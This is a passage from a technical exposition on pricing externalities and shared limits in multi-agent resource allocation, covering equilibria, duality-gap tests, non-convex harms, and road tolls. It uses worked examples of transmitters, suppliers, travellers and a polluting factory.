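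In their worked example, three suppliers must deliver 5 units in total. Each uses a road of its own and then a road that all three share, and every unit on a road costs its owner an amount equal to the traffic there. The suppliers' other costs are 2, 3 and 4 per unit. The cheapest plan has them deliver 13/6, 5/3 and 7/6 units, and λ is 49/3, the rate at which total cost rises with demand. Another unit from supplier 1 raises the cost of the others' 17/6 units on the shared road by 1 each. Supplier 1 therefore receives 49/3 − 17/6 = 13.5 per unit, and suppliers 2 and 3 receive 13 and 12.5. In the present notation the prices are −13.5, −13 and −12.5. (The calculation assumes honest cost figures, although supplier 1 could gain by misreporting its own.)

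This example also gives a reason to prefer own-action prices over prices on the whole profile. Xie and colleagues note that a supplier's actual cost need not be convex in everybody's amounts jointly, and the argument for own-action prices needs convexity only in the supplier's own amount. If supplier 1 also faced a personal price on the others' deliveries, it would receive 13/6 in compensation for each unit they sent. If it could then choose the whole profile, it would deliver nothing itself and have the others deliver as much as possible, because a supplier that ships nothing has no congestion cost. Own-action prices avoid this problem because supplier 1 chooses only its own amount.

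### Several equilibria at the correct prices

Own-action prices make the optimum an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. Take two agents with actions between 0 and 2, no shared limit, and utilities

u_1 = a_1 − (a_1 − 2a_2)²/2 and u_2 = a_2 − (a_2 − 2a_1)²/2.

Each agent gains 1 per unit of its own action and loses when that action strays from twice the other's. The total payoff is concave, with a maximum of 1 at (1, 1). At that point, raising a_1 slightly increases agent 1's payoff at a rate of 2 and reduces agent 2's at the same rate. These effects sum to zero, as they should without a shared limit. The price on each agent's own action is 2.

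At a price of 2, agent 1's best response is a_1 = 2a_2 − 1, cut off at 0 and 2, and agent 2's is a_2 = 2a_1 − 1 with the same cutoffs. Neither agent gains by changing its action alone at (1, 1), (0, 0) or (2, 2). At (0, 0) each would go below 0 if it could, and at (2, 2) each would go above 2. Total utility is 0 at (0, 0) and (2, 2).

Worse, the agents are unlikely to stay near the good equilibrium. If both start at 1.1 and keep responding to each other's last choice, they move to 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and then 2. If they start at 0.9, they go to 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and then 0. Each step doubles the distance from (1, 1), so even a small mistake by either agent grows.

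Xie and colleagues rule such cases out by assuming strict monotonicity. Write m_i(a) for the value to agent i of a little more of its own action at profile a. In terms of utilities, the assumption is that for any two different profiles a and b, the sum over all agents of

(m_i(b) − m_i(a)) × (b_i − a_i)

is negative. Loosely, when actions rise, the agents' marginal values of their own actions must fall on the whole, even after counting the effects that the agents have on each other.

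This leaves at most one equilibrium when each agent can choose its action independently. Suppose a and b were two different equilibria at the same prices. At a, agent i cannot gain by moving towards b_i, so (m_i(a) − p_i)(b_i − a_i) is zero or less. At b, it cannot gain by moving back, so (m_i(b) − p_i)(a_i − b_i) is also zero or less. Adding the two inequalities cancels the price p_i and shows that (m_i(b) − m_i(a))(b_i − a_i) is zero or more for every agent. The sum over agents therefore cannot be negative, which contradicts the assumption.

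The prices cancel, so changing them cannot affect whether the assumption holds. It fails in the two-agent example, where each m_i is 1 at (0, 0) and 3 at (2, 2), so the sum is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. The planner's problem still has a single solution, because the planner also counts each agent's effect on the other. The assumption holds for the three suppliers because one more unit of a supplier's own deliveries raises its marginal cost by 4, while one more unit from either of the others raises it by only 1.

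Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) proved uniqueness under a more general form of this assumption. As Su and van der Schaar set it out, each agent's term can carry its own positive weight, and strict monotonicity is the case of equal weights. They also quote Gabay and Moulin's condition for repeated best responses to settle on one equilibrium, which is that an agent's own action must affect its marginal value at least as strongly as all the other agents' actions combined. The two-agent example fails this condition because the agent's own action has strength 1 and the other agent's has strength 2.

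Personal prices on both actions do remove the bad outcomes. Agent 1 pays 2 per unit of a_1 and receives 2 per unit of a_2. Its payoff after these payments is −z − z²/2, where z = a_1 − 2a_2, which is largest at z = −1. Agent 1 therefore accepts exactly the profiles with a_1 = 2a_2 − 1, and agent 2 accepts exactly those with a_2 = 2a_1 − 1. The only profile both accept is (1, 1). At (0, 0), for example, agent 1 would ask for a_2 to rise to 0.5, which would raise its payoff from 0 to 0.5.

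The extra prices do this only if someone also asks the agents about whole action profiles and waits until they agree. If each agent chose only its own action, agent 1 could not change the payment it receives for a_2. Its best response would still be 2a_2 − 1, and all three equilibria would remain.

Another remedy is to keep the own-action design but update the prices as the actions change. Su and van der Schaar analyse gradient play, in which users repeatedly announce the marginal harm at the current profile. Each user then takes a small step in the direction that raises its own utility net of these prices, which also raises total utility. At (0, 0) in the two-agent example, neither action does marginal harm, so both prices start at zero and both agents raise their actions. If both agents are at the same level a, their net marginal value is 1 − a, so they move towards 1 from either 0 or 2.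 The bad equilibria exist only because the designer fixes the prices at 2 before the agents reach (1, 1). Updating creates another difficulty, because an agent's action now influences its future prices.

### When one price for everybody is enough

The common price that uses up the transmitters' supply is 7. At that price they take 12 − 7 = 5, 10 − 7 = 3 and 8 − 7 = 1 units, for a total utility of 63. The supply goes to the agents willing to pay most for it, and none of them accounts for the noise they cause the others. At this split, the next unit adds 6 to total utility if agent 3 uses it but only 2 if agent 1 does, because agent 1's power already does five times as much marginal harm to the others as agent 3's.

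This loss disappears if agents affect one another only through the shared limit, as in Kelly, Maulloo and Tan's data networks. Every l_ki with k ≠ i is then zero, so the formula for p_i gives mu for every agent.

A common price can also work when there are externalities, provided that they depend only on the total load S. Let agent i's utility be v_i(a_i) − h_i(S). Another unit from anybody raises S by one, so agent i's own-action price is

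p_i = mu + (the sum of h_k′(S) over all the other agents k),

where h_k′ is the marginal harm to agent k. Each agent's price leaves out the harm it does to itself, since it already takes that into account. If every agent suffers equally from the load, the prices are all the same. They are also nearly the same if there are so many agents that each one's own suffering is a negligible part of the total.

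The three suppliers do not quite qualify. The congestion on their shared road depends only on the total, but a large supplier bears more of the congestion it causes than a small one does, so it needs a smaller deduction. Supplier 1 therefore receives 13.5 and supplier 3 receives 12.5. A common payment of 13 would also bring in 5 units, with the suppliers delivering 2, 5/3 and 4/3, at a total cost of 47.89 instead of 47.83. This extra cost is small and would shrink further if many small firms replaced the three suppliers.

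Road tolls are the standard application, because a single driver is a tiny part of the traffic and slows everyone else by the same amount whoever the driver is. The toll can therefore be the same for everyone, even when drivers want very different things. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (Su, Mehr and Sastry, 2026) lets each traveller have a separate value for every destination and shows that one price per road supports the optimum. That price is the marginal delay a traveller causes to others on the road, plus the multiplier on the road's capacity limit if it has one. The result assumes that a traveller's utility is the value of the destination minus the delay, with delay counting equally for everyone, and that total delay on each road (the number of users times the delay each one has) is convex in the number of users.

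In one example of the model, 9 units of travellers choose between two destinations, each at the end of its own road. Their values for the two destinations are spread evenly over all pairs of numbers from 0 to 3. With x units of traffic, the delay is 6x + 33 on road 1 and 4x on road 2. Without tolls, 0.5 units take road 1 and 8.5 take road 2, with delays of 36 and 34. Only travellers who value road 1's destination at least 2 more than the other take road 1.

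At the optimum, 2 units take road 1 and 7 take road 2. The delays are 45 and 28, so total delay falls from 307 to 286. The 1.5 units of travellers who switch also reach a destination they like better. The toll on each road is its traffic times the rate at which delay grows with traffic, which gives 2 × 6 = 12 on road 1 and 7 × 4 = 28 on road 2. Delay and toll add up to 57 on road 1 and 56 on road 2, so a traveller takes road 1 if its destination is worth at least 1 more.

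A common price is the same for every traveller, but the two roads still need different prices. A toll of 20 on both roads would not affect traffic, since travellers would pay it whichever road they took. Everyone in this example must travel, so only the difference of 16 between the tolls matters, and a toll of 16 on road 2 alone would produce the same traffic.

A lorry that takes up as much room as two cars can pay two tolls, so the price per unit of load is the same for both. This design fails when the harm depends on more than the total load, as with transmitters whose signals reach only some neighbours.

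### Where to put the shared limit

With the scarcity term mu in the price, no agent needs to know the shared limit. A designer might prefer to charge only for harm and require each agent to stay within whatever part of the limit the others leave unused. For the three transmitters, the harm charges are 4, 3 and 2 (the same numbers as their optimal powers, by coincidence). At these prices they would want 8, 7 and 6 units, a total of 21, but only 9 are available.

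Any split of the 9 units in which no agent uses more than it wants is then an equilibrium, because no agent wants to use less and none has room to use more. Both (4, 3, 2) and (0, 3, 6) are such splits, but total utility at the second is only 33. The example with two transmitters had the same problem without prices.

At each of these equilibria, the limit has a multiplier in each agent's own problem, and the multipliers can differ. They are 8 − a_1 for agent 1, 7 − a_2 for agent 2 and 6 − a_3 for agent 3. At (0, 3, 6) they are 8, 4 and 0, so slightly loosening the limit would benefit agent 1 at a rate of 8 per unit and agent 3 not at all. In Rosen's normalised equilibrium, the ratios between the multipliers are chosen in advance. If the multipliers must be equal, each is 4 and the equilibrium is (4, 3, 2), the central optimum.

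Equal ratios matter because the planner has only one multiplier for the limit. If agent 1's multiplier had to be half of the others', the normalised equilibrium would be (5.6, 2.2, 1.2), with a total of 61.16. Without the harm charges, equal multipliers would make 12 − a_1, 10 − a_2 and 8 − a_3 equal, which gives (5, 3, 1), the same outcome as a common price of 7. A normalised equilibrium shares out the limit as a market for it would, so it ignores any harm that the agents' prices leave out.

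Agents who each watch only their own room have no reason to arrive at equal multipliers, so someone must coordinate them. Pavel (2005), in *An Extension of Duality and Hierarchical Decomposition to a Game-Theoretic Framework*, uses two levels. At the lower level, the agents play a game without the shared limit and pay a multiplier for the room they use. At the upper level, a coordinator sets the multiplier. With their harm charges in place, the transmitters demand 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 units at a multiplier of 3 and 9 units at a multiplier of 4. Flam and Ruszczynski (2008), in *Finding Normalized Equilibrium in Convex-Concave Games*, design fairly decentralised methods for a related class of games, but these too need repeated coordination on the way to equilibrium because of the joint constraints.

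In the suppliers' example, as Xie and colleagues state the game, each supplier must keep the total at 5 when it considers a change. Once the other two have fixed their amounts, only one amount meets this requirement, so the supplier has no choice. Every split of the 5 units is therefore an equilibrium, even though strict monotonicity holds. Their proof leaves the requirement out of the suppliers' conditions, and the example then has only one equilibrium. At prices of 13.5, 13 and 12.5 per unit, the suppliers deliver exactly 5 units in total, although none of them is required to keep the total at 5.

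With very many tiny agents, keeping a hard limit in each agent's own problem can have the opposite effect and leave no equilibrium. Su and colleagues point out that a single traveller cannot change the traffic on a road, so a road that is exactly full looks open to anyone considering it. Suppose road 2 could hold only 6.5 units and there were no tolls. When road 2 was full, the delay would be 26 there and 48 on road 1, so everyone on road 1 would want to switch. If any of them did, road 2 would be over its limit, which in this model is so bad for its users that they would all rather leave.

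Tolls restore an equilibrium. Charging travellers for the delay they cause others requires a toll of 2.5 × 6 = 15 on road 1 and 6.5 × 4 = 26 on road 2, and the capacity multiplier adds about 10.2 on road 2. At these tolls exactly 6.5 units choose road 2, and nobody has to turn drivers away. Su and colleagues note that the multiplier can also be read as a queueing delay. A wait worth 10.2 at the entrance to road 2 would keep the same number of drivers off it, but the 6.5 units of drivers who waited would lose time worth about 66.5 in total, whereas a toll only transfers money.

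With a few large agents, it can make sense to keep the limit as a backstop even when the price includes mu. Suppose the designer sets each transmitter's price 0.1 too low. The transmitters would want 4.1, 3.1 and 2.1 units, 0.3 more than the supply, so the limit forces at least one of them to use less. Even if one agent takes the whole cut, total utility is 64.94.

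## Checking that supporting prices exist

With a start-up cost of 10, transmitter 1 stayed silent at its price of 8, although the planner wanted it to transmit. Another set of prices might have worked. It is impossible to try every set, but the duality gap shows whether any would work. This gap is the difference between the best attainable total and the lowest upper bound on that total that can be derived from prices.

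### The duality-gap test

Suppose first that agents affect one another only by sharing a supply of c units, and that all pay a common price p. Agent i's surplus is u_i(a_i) − p·a_i. Let s_i(p) be the largest surplus it can get at that price, and add up these surpluses and the value of the supply:

B(p) = s_1(p) + ... + s_n(p) + p·c.

For any profile a that fits within the supply, rearranging gives

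B(p) minus the total utility at a equals the sum over agents of s_i(p) − (u_i(a_i) − p·a_i), plus p times the supply that a leaves unused.

No term on the right can be negative, so for every price p, B(p) is an upper bound on the attainable total utility. The right side is zero exactly when every agent already has its best choice at price p and any unused supply has a price of zero. These are the conditions for p to be a clearing price that supports a, so p supports a if and only if B(p) equals the total utility at a.

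Harks (2019), in *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification*, proves this equivalence between supporting prices and a zero duality gap as Theorem 2.3, for several resources and in terms of costs. The proof splits the Lagrangian into one problem per player, which is possible because each player's cost depends only on its own choice and the load on a resource is the sum of what the players use. It then proves each direction with a short chain of equations and inequalities. Earlier writers knew that a zero gap yields prices. Harks compares the other direction, that supporting prices imply a zero gap, to the result that every competitive equilibrium is efficient.

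The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the utilities or choice sets, so it covers start-up costs and goods that come in whole units. It also implies that if the planner has several best profiles, a price that supports one supports them all.

Harks also covers congestion by letting a player's cost depend on the total loads the prices are meant to produce, provided the player takes those loads as given. In many congestion games, prices can still produce the intended loads when each player accounts for its own effect on them.

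### The same test for personal prices

Local copies extend the argument to agents who affect one another directly. Agent i chooses its own copy of the whole action profile, and an extra player with no utility of its own chooses the actual actions. Each equation x_ij = a_j acts as a supply limit, written as two inequalities so that Harks's non-negative prices apply. As before, every column of personal prices must add up to mu.

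The upper bound is then mu times the supply plus the total the agents have left after each pays for its favourite profile. Personal prices that support the central optimum exist if and only if some choice of prices lowers this bound to the best total. For the three transmitters without start-up costs, the bound came to 65, the best total.

With a start-up cost of 10, agent 1 prefers to stay silent at the old prices. Its part of the sum falls from 11.25 to 3.25, its compensation net of harm. The bound is then 57 and the best total is 55. The gap of 2 is what agent 1 would lose by transmitting. Other prices lower the bound, but only to about 55.17, with mu at 3.76 and an own price of 7.53 for agent 1, which makes it indifferent between silence and 4.47 units. A gap of 0.17 remains, so no personal prices support (4, 3, 2). Supporting prices exist only for start-up costs of up to 8, which is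 what agent 1 gains from its own power at a price of 8.

The test for own-action prices is weaker, because each agent's optimal action only has to be its best choice at some price when the others take their optimal actions. The three suppliers pass this test but fail the one for personal prices.

### Convexity and room to spare

Let V(c) be the best attainable total when the supply is c. A price p supports the optimum at c exactly when the straight line through that point with slope p never falls below V:

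V(c′) ≤ V(c) + p(c′ − c) for every other supply c′.

With concave utilities and convex limits, V is concave, and a concave curve has such a line at every point inside the range where it is defined. The line can be vertical only at the edge of that range, and a vertical line would require an infinite price. Slater's condition rules this out by requiring some profile a that strictly satisfies the limit, g(a) < 0. The limit could then be slightly tighter and the problem would still have a solution, so the actual limit is not at the edge.

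Suppose one agent has utility 5a and its only permitted action is zero. The limit a² ≤ 0 describes this set correctly, but no action satisfies it strictly. The gradient condition is 5 = lambda × 2a, and no multiplier lambda satisfies it at a = 0 because the right side is zero. An agent that pays lambda per unit of a² chooses a = 5/(2·lambda), which approaches zero as lambda rises but never reaches it. The upper bound on total utility, 25/(4·lambda), also approaches the true best total of zero without reaching it. Harks counts the gap as zero only if some price attains the bound, so the gap here does not count as zero.

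The limits a ≤ 0 and −a ≤ 0 describe the same set as a² ≤ 0. With these two limits, the gradient condition becomes 5 = lambda_1 − lambda_2, which holds when lambda_1 = 5 and lambda_2 = 0. Relaxing a² ≤ 0 to a² ≤ c would raise the best total to 5√c, which has infinite slope at c = 0. Relaxing a ≤ 0 to a ≤ c would raise it to 5c, which has a slope of 5.

Linear constraints are generally safer because they don't need slack, only a feasible profile that is not on the edge of the agents' own choice sets. This matters for local copies, since an equation such as x_ij = a_j can never have slack.

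Slater's condition is the one to check for convex problems, because the weaker condition in Harks's Corollary 2.6 does not guarantee that a price exists. The corollary requires a point in the relative interior of the set of permitted profiles, which is the set without its edges. Every non-empty convex set has such a point, and for a set containing only zero the point is zero itself. As worded, the corollary therefore implies that a price exists in the case a² ≤ 0, where there is none.

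Sharma and Teneketzis have the same problem. They describe each user's permitted actions with a single convex function f_i and treat the KKT conditions as necessary at the optimum, but their model allows the permitted set to contain only zero. Any smooth convex function that is positive everywhere except at zero has its minimum at zero, so its slope there is zero, as with a².

Their advertising example contains such sets. One advertiser and the web publisher have no group of advertisements of their own, so the model gives each of them a dummy action with a maximum of zero. This is harmless because nobody's utility depends on the dummy actions and a multiplier of zero satisfies the conditions. The step would fail if somebody did care about an action fixed at zero. Writing each permitted set as an interval with two linear limits fixes the step, and the rest of their proof of Theorem 2(a) still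 holds.

### Two examples with whole units

Suppose two indivisible units of a good are for sale. Agent 1 values a pair at 3 and a single unit at nothing. Agent 2 values one or more units at 2. The planner gives both units to agent 1, for a total value of 3.

At a common price p, agent 1 buys the pair only if 2p is at most 3, so p must be at most 1.5. Agent 2 buys nothing only if p is at least 2, so no common price meets both conditions. The gap between the upper bound and the best total confirms this. The bound is lowest at p = 1.5, where agent 1 has no surplus, agent 2 has 0.5 and the supply is worth 3. This gives a bound of 3.5, which is 0.5 above the best total of 3.

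Separate prices do support the optimum. If agent 1 pays 1 per unit and agent 2 pays 2.5, agent 1 buys the pair and agent 2 buys nothing. But prices of 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2 also lead to an outcome that both agents accept. Agent 1 stays out because its pair would cost 4, agent 2 buys one unit, and the total is only 2. With separate prices, both agents accepting an outcome therefore no longer shows that it is optimal. That conclusion depended on every column of prices adding up to the same mu, and here each column contains only one price.

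Letting each agent also pay or receive money for the other's purchases does not help. Agent 2 will ask for agent 1 to have both units only if agent 2's price on them is zero or less, so the first column adds up to at most 1.5. Agent 1 will ask for agent 2 to have nothing only if agent 1's price on agent 2's units is zero or more, so the second column adds up to at least 2.

In the other example, agent 1 values one unit at 1 and two units at 10, and agent 2 values one or more units at 20. The best plan gives each of them one unit, for a total value of 21. Agent 1 prefers one unit to none only if the price is at most 1, and prefers one unit to two only if the price is at least 9. So no price per unit leads agent 1 to buy exactly one unit, even a price that applies only to agent 1.

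The lowest upper bound is 25, at a price of 5, which leaves a gap of 4. A straight line from agent 1's value for nothing (0) to its value for two units (10) passes through 5 at one unit. The true value there is only 1, and this difference of 4 accounts for the whole gap. In the example with the pair, each agent's part of the best plan lies on such a line, but the two agents need different prices.

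For problems with finitely many choices, Harks tests this with a linear program, an optimisation with a linear objective and linear constraints. The planner may give each agent a weighted mixture of its possible choices, and only the average use has to fit within the supply. Clearing prices exist if and only if some best plan of this relaxed problem uses no mixtures. In the example with the pair, the best relaxed plan gives agent 2 one unit and agent 1 a 50% chance of a pair, for a total value of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. In the other example, it gives agent 2 one unit and agent 1 a 50% chance of two units, for a total of 20 + 5 = 25. Both plans need a mixture, so neither example has a common price.

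In both examples, a second unit is worth more to agent 1 than the first. If each additional unit is instead worth less to an agent than the one before, a common supporting price for identical units always exists. The planner serves the highest values first, and any price between the lowest value served and the highest value not served clears the supply.

The linear program also shows that, unless P = NP, clearing prices must sometimes fail to exist in certain problems. If each agent can quickly work out what to buy at given prices, a computer can solve the linear program quickly, even when the number of possible choices is enormous. If clearing prices always existed, this would be a fast way to solve the planner's problem. But some planner's problems are NP-hard even when the individual choices are easy, which means that nobody expects a fast general method for them. Harks credits this argument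 to Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen.

### Harm that levels off

Starrett (1972), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in the theory of externalities*, argued that harmful externalities create a non-convexity of their own, separate from those caused by start-up costs and goods that come only in whole units. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, explains that pollution reduces what a firm can produce, but never below zero, because the firm can shut down. Once output reaches zero, more pollution does no further harm, so the firm's losses rise with pollution and then level off.

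Suppose a factory gains 12a − a²/2 from emitting a units of smoke. A laundry next door earns 25 − a²/4 if it stays open and nothing if it closes, so it closes when smoke exceeds 10 units. The best plan is 8 units of smoke with the laundry open, for a total of 64 + 9 = 73. If the laundry closed, the factory would emit 12 units and the total would be 72.

At 8 units of smoke, the marginal harm to the laundry is 4. In Arrow's markets the factory would pay the laundry 4 for each unit, and at that price the factory wants 8. If the laundry stays open and accepts 8 units, it ends up with 9 + 32 = 41. If it closes, it can ask for 20 units and collect 80, or ask for 200 and collect 800. No price clears this market, because at any positive compensation per unit the laundry gains by closing and asking for ever more smoke, while at zero or less it asks for none and the factory wants at least 12 units.

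Boyd and Conley (1997), in *Fundamental nonconvexities in Arrovian markets and a Coasian solution*, replied that the failure comes from how Starrett's markets are set up, not from externalities as such. In Murty's summary of their reasons, nobody could really sell unlimited rights to pollute, because air, water and land can absorb only so much waste. Boyd and Conley treat this capacity as a limited resource that agents own and trade. Smith and Conley (2004), in *Existence and Efficiency of a Price-Taking Equilibrium in an Economy*, extend the model to firms that suffer from externalities and prove by largely standard methods that equilibria exist. *Externality, Convexity and Institutions* goes further and denies that harmful externalities have any special link with non-convexity, arguing that an externality is only a good that lacks a market.

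A tight enough limit on the rights helps the laundry and the factory. If the laundry can sell at most 10 units at a price of 4, closing brings in 40, which is less than the 41 it gets by staying open, so it asks for 8 and the price works. If it can sell 12, closing brings in 48. No price works then, because the lowest bound is about 75.6 and the best total is 73. Murty's answer depends on the type of good. Non-convexity is not fundamental when people value a natural resource in limited supply, such as clean water, but it remains when the harm comes from something that firms can keep producing, such as pollution.

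Radio transmitters have the same problem, but the squared noise terms in the earlier examples hid it. In the standard formula that Su and van der Schaar use, a link's data rate is the logarithm to base 2 of 1 + signal/(background noise + interference). With a signal of 15 and background noise of 1, the rate is 4 bits with no interference, 2 bits with 4 units and 1 bit with 14 units. The first 4 units of interference reduce the rate by 2 bits, and the next 10 reduce it by only 1 more. A receiver paid a fixed amount per unit of interference would therefore choose either none or as much as it could get, never an amount in between.

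Own-action prices avoid this because the victim doesn't choose an amount of harm. The factory pays 4 per unit and emits 8 units, and the laundry takes the smoke as given and stays open. But the designer can no longer be sure that the outcome is best. If the laundry has already closed, smoke does no marginal harm, the correct charge appears to be zero, the factory emits 12 units, and the laundry has no reason to reopen. The charge still equals the marginal harm, but the total is 72. Murty traces the general point to Baumol and Bradford, who showed in 1972 that strong enough externalities can make the economy as a whole non-convex, so an outcome with taxes that look correct may not be efficient.

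Murty would use quantities as well as prices. Following an idea of Foley's, everyone affected decides unanimously how much of the public good or harm there should be, while firms respond to market prices. The drawback is that unanimous agreement requires bargaining. But Murty also cites Hurwicz's result that no decentralised scheme with a limited number of signals can guarantee efficiency in every economy with externalities.

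### Schedules, mixtures and large numbers

When no price per unit works, a designer can charge for the total amount instead. The example with the pair needs a quantity discount. If one unit costs 2.1 and two units cost 2.9, agent 1 buys the pair and agent 2 buys nothing. The other example needs a quantity surcharge. If one unit costs 0.5 and two units cost 10, each agent buys one. In each example, both agents face the same price schedule.

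With a start-up cost, one extra payment is enough to support the optimum. Transmitter 1 can pay 8 per unit as before and receive 2.5 if it transmits at all. At 4 units, it gains 8 after paying for its power, spends 10 on starting up and receives 2.5, so it is 0.5 better off than if it stayed silent. The price per unit still determines how much power it uses, and the lump sum only affects whether it transmits.

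In *Optimal Pricing in Markets with Non-Convex Costs*, Azizan, Su and colleagues study payment schedules for suppliers who must together meet a fixed demand. Some set of schedules always supports the cheapest plan, because the operator can pay each supplier exactly its cost at the planned amount and no more than its cost at any other amount. They call this "dictatorial" pricing. It can support any plan, so it offers no evidence that the plan is the best one. The operator also has to know every supplier's costs to write the schedules. Their alternative restricts the schedules to a simple form, such as straight lines with a few kinks, and looks for the plan and schedules that meet the demand with the lowest total payment while leaving every supplier content with its planned amount.

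The mixtures in the relaxed problem can be carried out in practice if agents can take turns and supply can carry over from one day to the next. Over two days with two units each, agent 2 could have one unit every day and agent 1 a pair on one of the days. That uses all 4 units and gives an average value of 3.5 a day, which is the upper bound. Harks notes that the relaxed problem can also represent agents who choose at random, but the load then matches the supply only on average.

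With many agents, mixtures matter less. Suppose there are 100 agents of each type from the example with the pair, and 200 units. If every agent of type 2 gets one unit and half of the agents of type 1 get pairs, the total is 350, which equals the upper bound. At the common price of 1.5, agents of type 1 are indifferent between buying a pair and buying nothing. With 101 agents of each type and 202 units, the upper bound is 353.5 and the best total is 353, so the gap is still 0.5, but across 202 agents.

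The Shapley-Folkman theorem generalizes this. *Frank-Wolfe meets Shapley-Folkman* (2024) uses it to show that a relaxed problem with m shared limits has a best plan in which at most m + 1 agents need mixtures and the rest make ordinary choices. The gap therefore has a bound that depends on the number of limits and on how far the utilities are from concave, but not on the number of agents. *An Approximate Shapley-Folkman Theorem* (2017) notes that only limits that bind at the optimum count. *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation* (Bi and Tang, 2016) tightens the bound further. *Two-stage stochastic algorithm for solving large-scale (non)-convex separable optimization problems* (2026) notes that the theorem gives no way to construct a solution that achieves the bound, and designs an algorithm for that purpose.

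The theorem is much less useful for personal prices. Local copies add an equation for every agent that an action affects, so the number of constraints grows with the number of agents. For example, a thousand laundries on the same street are all exposed to the same smoke, so half of them can't get 5 units while the other half get 12. Their non-convexities add up, whereas those of buyers who share a supply average out.

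### When agents are indifferent

A duality gap of zero ensures that the optimum is among each agent's best choices, but an agent with several best choices may pick another. Suppose agent 1 values each unit at 3 and agent 2 values each unit at 2. Each can use at most 9 units, and the supply is 9. The planner gives all 9 units to agent 1, and any price from 2 to 3 supports this. At a price of 3, agent 1 gains nothing from any unit and may buy none. At a price of 2, agent 2 may ask for 9 units on top of agent 1's 9. At a price of 2.5, the planner's allocation is each agent's only best choice.

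The multiplier in this example is not unique. One more unit of supply would go to agent 2 and add 2 to the total, while one unit less would reduce agent 1's utility by 3. Every multiplier from 2 to 3 satisfies the KKT conditions. A solver may well return 2 or 3, so a designer working with linear utilities should find the whole range and choose a price inside it. If agent 1 could use unlimited amounts, only a price of 3 would clear the supply, and agent 1 would be indifferent about how much to buy at that price.

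Goods that come in whole units often produce ties. Hsu, Morgenstern and colleagues (2015), in *Do Prices Coordinate Markets?*, show that the lowest clearing prices, which many natural market processes reach, always leave some buyers indifferent. In their example there are as many goods as buyers, and each buyer values both its own good and one particular good, g, at 1. The lowest clearing prices are all zero, so with ten buyers, all ten may try to take the single unit of g. If they choose at random, about half of them will.

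In this case a small change is enough. At a price of 0.1 for g and zero for everything else, every buyer strictly prefers its own good, and the buyer whose own good is g still buys it. But somebody has to know which good's price to raise, and Hsu and colleagues object that relying on a coordinator who knows the whole market would defeat the purpose of having a market. They instead propose a condition on the buyers' values, which is that no combination of one or more of them, each added or subtracted, equals exactly zero. If this holds and each buyer wants a single good, then at the lowest clearing prices each good attracts at most one buyer too many, which matters little when a good has hundreds of units.

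The version of Harks's test for unique outcomes does not remove this problem. A target is uniquely enforceable if exactly one profile both produces the intended loads and gives every player a best choice. The target for the ten buyers meets this definition at prices of zero, because only one assignment gives each good to exactly one buyer who wants it, but nothing makes the buyers choose that assignment.

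Sometimes no fixed prices that support an optimal plan can break the ties between buyers' choices. Suppose three buyers each want one good. Buyer 1 values goods A and B at 1 each, buyer 2 values B and C at 1 each, and buyer 3 values C and A at 1 each. The planner can reach the best total of 3 by giving buyers 1, 2 and 3 goods A, B and C respectively, or B, C and A. Prices that support one plan also support the other, so each buyer must be indifferent between the two goods it values. If buyer 1 takes A and buyer 2 then takes C, only B is left for buyer 3, who does not want it, and the total is 2.

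A seller can prevent this by changing the prices after each purchase. Once buyer 1 has taken A, the seller raises the price of C to 0.1 and leaves B free. Buyer 2 now prefers B and buyer 3 still buys C, whichever of them arrives first. Cohen-Addad and co-authors first showed that such prices always exist when each buyer wants one good. Bérczi, Bérczi-Kovács and Szögi (2021) also prove this in *A dual approach for dynamic pricing in multi-demand markets*, and extend it to buyers who want two goods each, and to up to three buyers who want any number, provided that every best plan gives each buyer as many goods as it can use. The seller has to know every buyer's values, but not the order in which the buyers will come.

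## Where the money goes and who gains

At the optimum of (4, 3, 2), agent 1 pays 32 for its own power and receives 4.5 and 2 for the noise from agents 2 and 3, a net payment of 25.5. Agent 2 pays a net 11, and agent 3 receives a net 0.5. Together the three transmitters pay 36, which is the multiplier of 4 times the supply of 9.

### What the prices collect

For every linear limit, the agents' total payment is the multiplier mu times the capacity in use. Together they pay a_j times the sum of column j in the price table for agent j's action, and that sum is mu times the weight of a_j in the limit. Adding over the actions gives the total, which is mu times the whole capacity if the limit binds and zero otherwise, because mu is then zero. When agent 3's power used up the supply at twice the rate and the supply was 13, the multiplier was 2, so the agents would pay 26.

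Without a shared limit, the payments sum to zero, so money only moves between agents. At the optimum with unlimited power, (6, 5, 4), agent 1 pays 15.5, of which 1 goes to agent 2 and 14.5 to agent 3.

The agents pay a different total when the limit is curved. If the squares of their actions may add up to at most c, they pay 2·mu·c in total. For any convex limit that allows everyone to do nothing, the total is zero or more, so the designer never has to add money.

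When agents must meet a requirement, the administrator pays them instead of collecting from them, and someone who wants the requirement met has to provide the money. In the scheme of Xie and colleagues, the three suppliers who must deliver 5 units receive 65.5 from the administrator, while their costs come to 47.83.

A designer who charges the transmitters only for their own power collects 32 + 21 + 12 = 65, which happens to equal total utility. This is 29 more than under personal prices, which pass the charge for noise on to the agents that hear it. If the designer kept all 65, agents 2 and 3 would have net utilities of −0.5 and −4.25. Paying the three agents fixed sums of 6.5, 10 and 12.5 brings their bills back to the 25.5, 11 and −0.5 they would face under personal prices.

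### Returning the surplus

If a company owns the power supply, it may keep the 36 as rent. If nobody outside the group has a claim to the money, the agents will want it back, since otherwise they keep only 29 of the 65 they produce. The table shows what happens if each agent gets 12 back.

| | Utility from the actions | Payment | Payoff after paying | Payoff with a rebate of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
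| Agent 1 | 36.75 | 25.5 | 11.25 | 23.25 |
| Agent 2 | 20.5 | 11 | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| Agent 3 | 7.75 | −0.5 | 8.25 | 20.25 |
| Total | 65 | 36 | 29 | 65 |

A rebate leaves an agent's choices unchanged only if it does not depend on what the agent does. If the operator returned 4 for every unit of power used, the rebate would cancel the scarcity charge, and the transmitters would request 21 units again.

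Giving each agent a third of the net revenue weakens the prices. Another unit of power for agent 1 raises its payment by 8 and the payouts to the others by 4, so net revenue rises by 4 and agent 1's rebate by 1.33. Agent 1 then effectively pays 6.67 for the unit instead of 8. All three agents would ask for more power, 13 units in total. The price error equals mu divided by the number of agents, so it would be negligible with a thousand agents.

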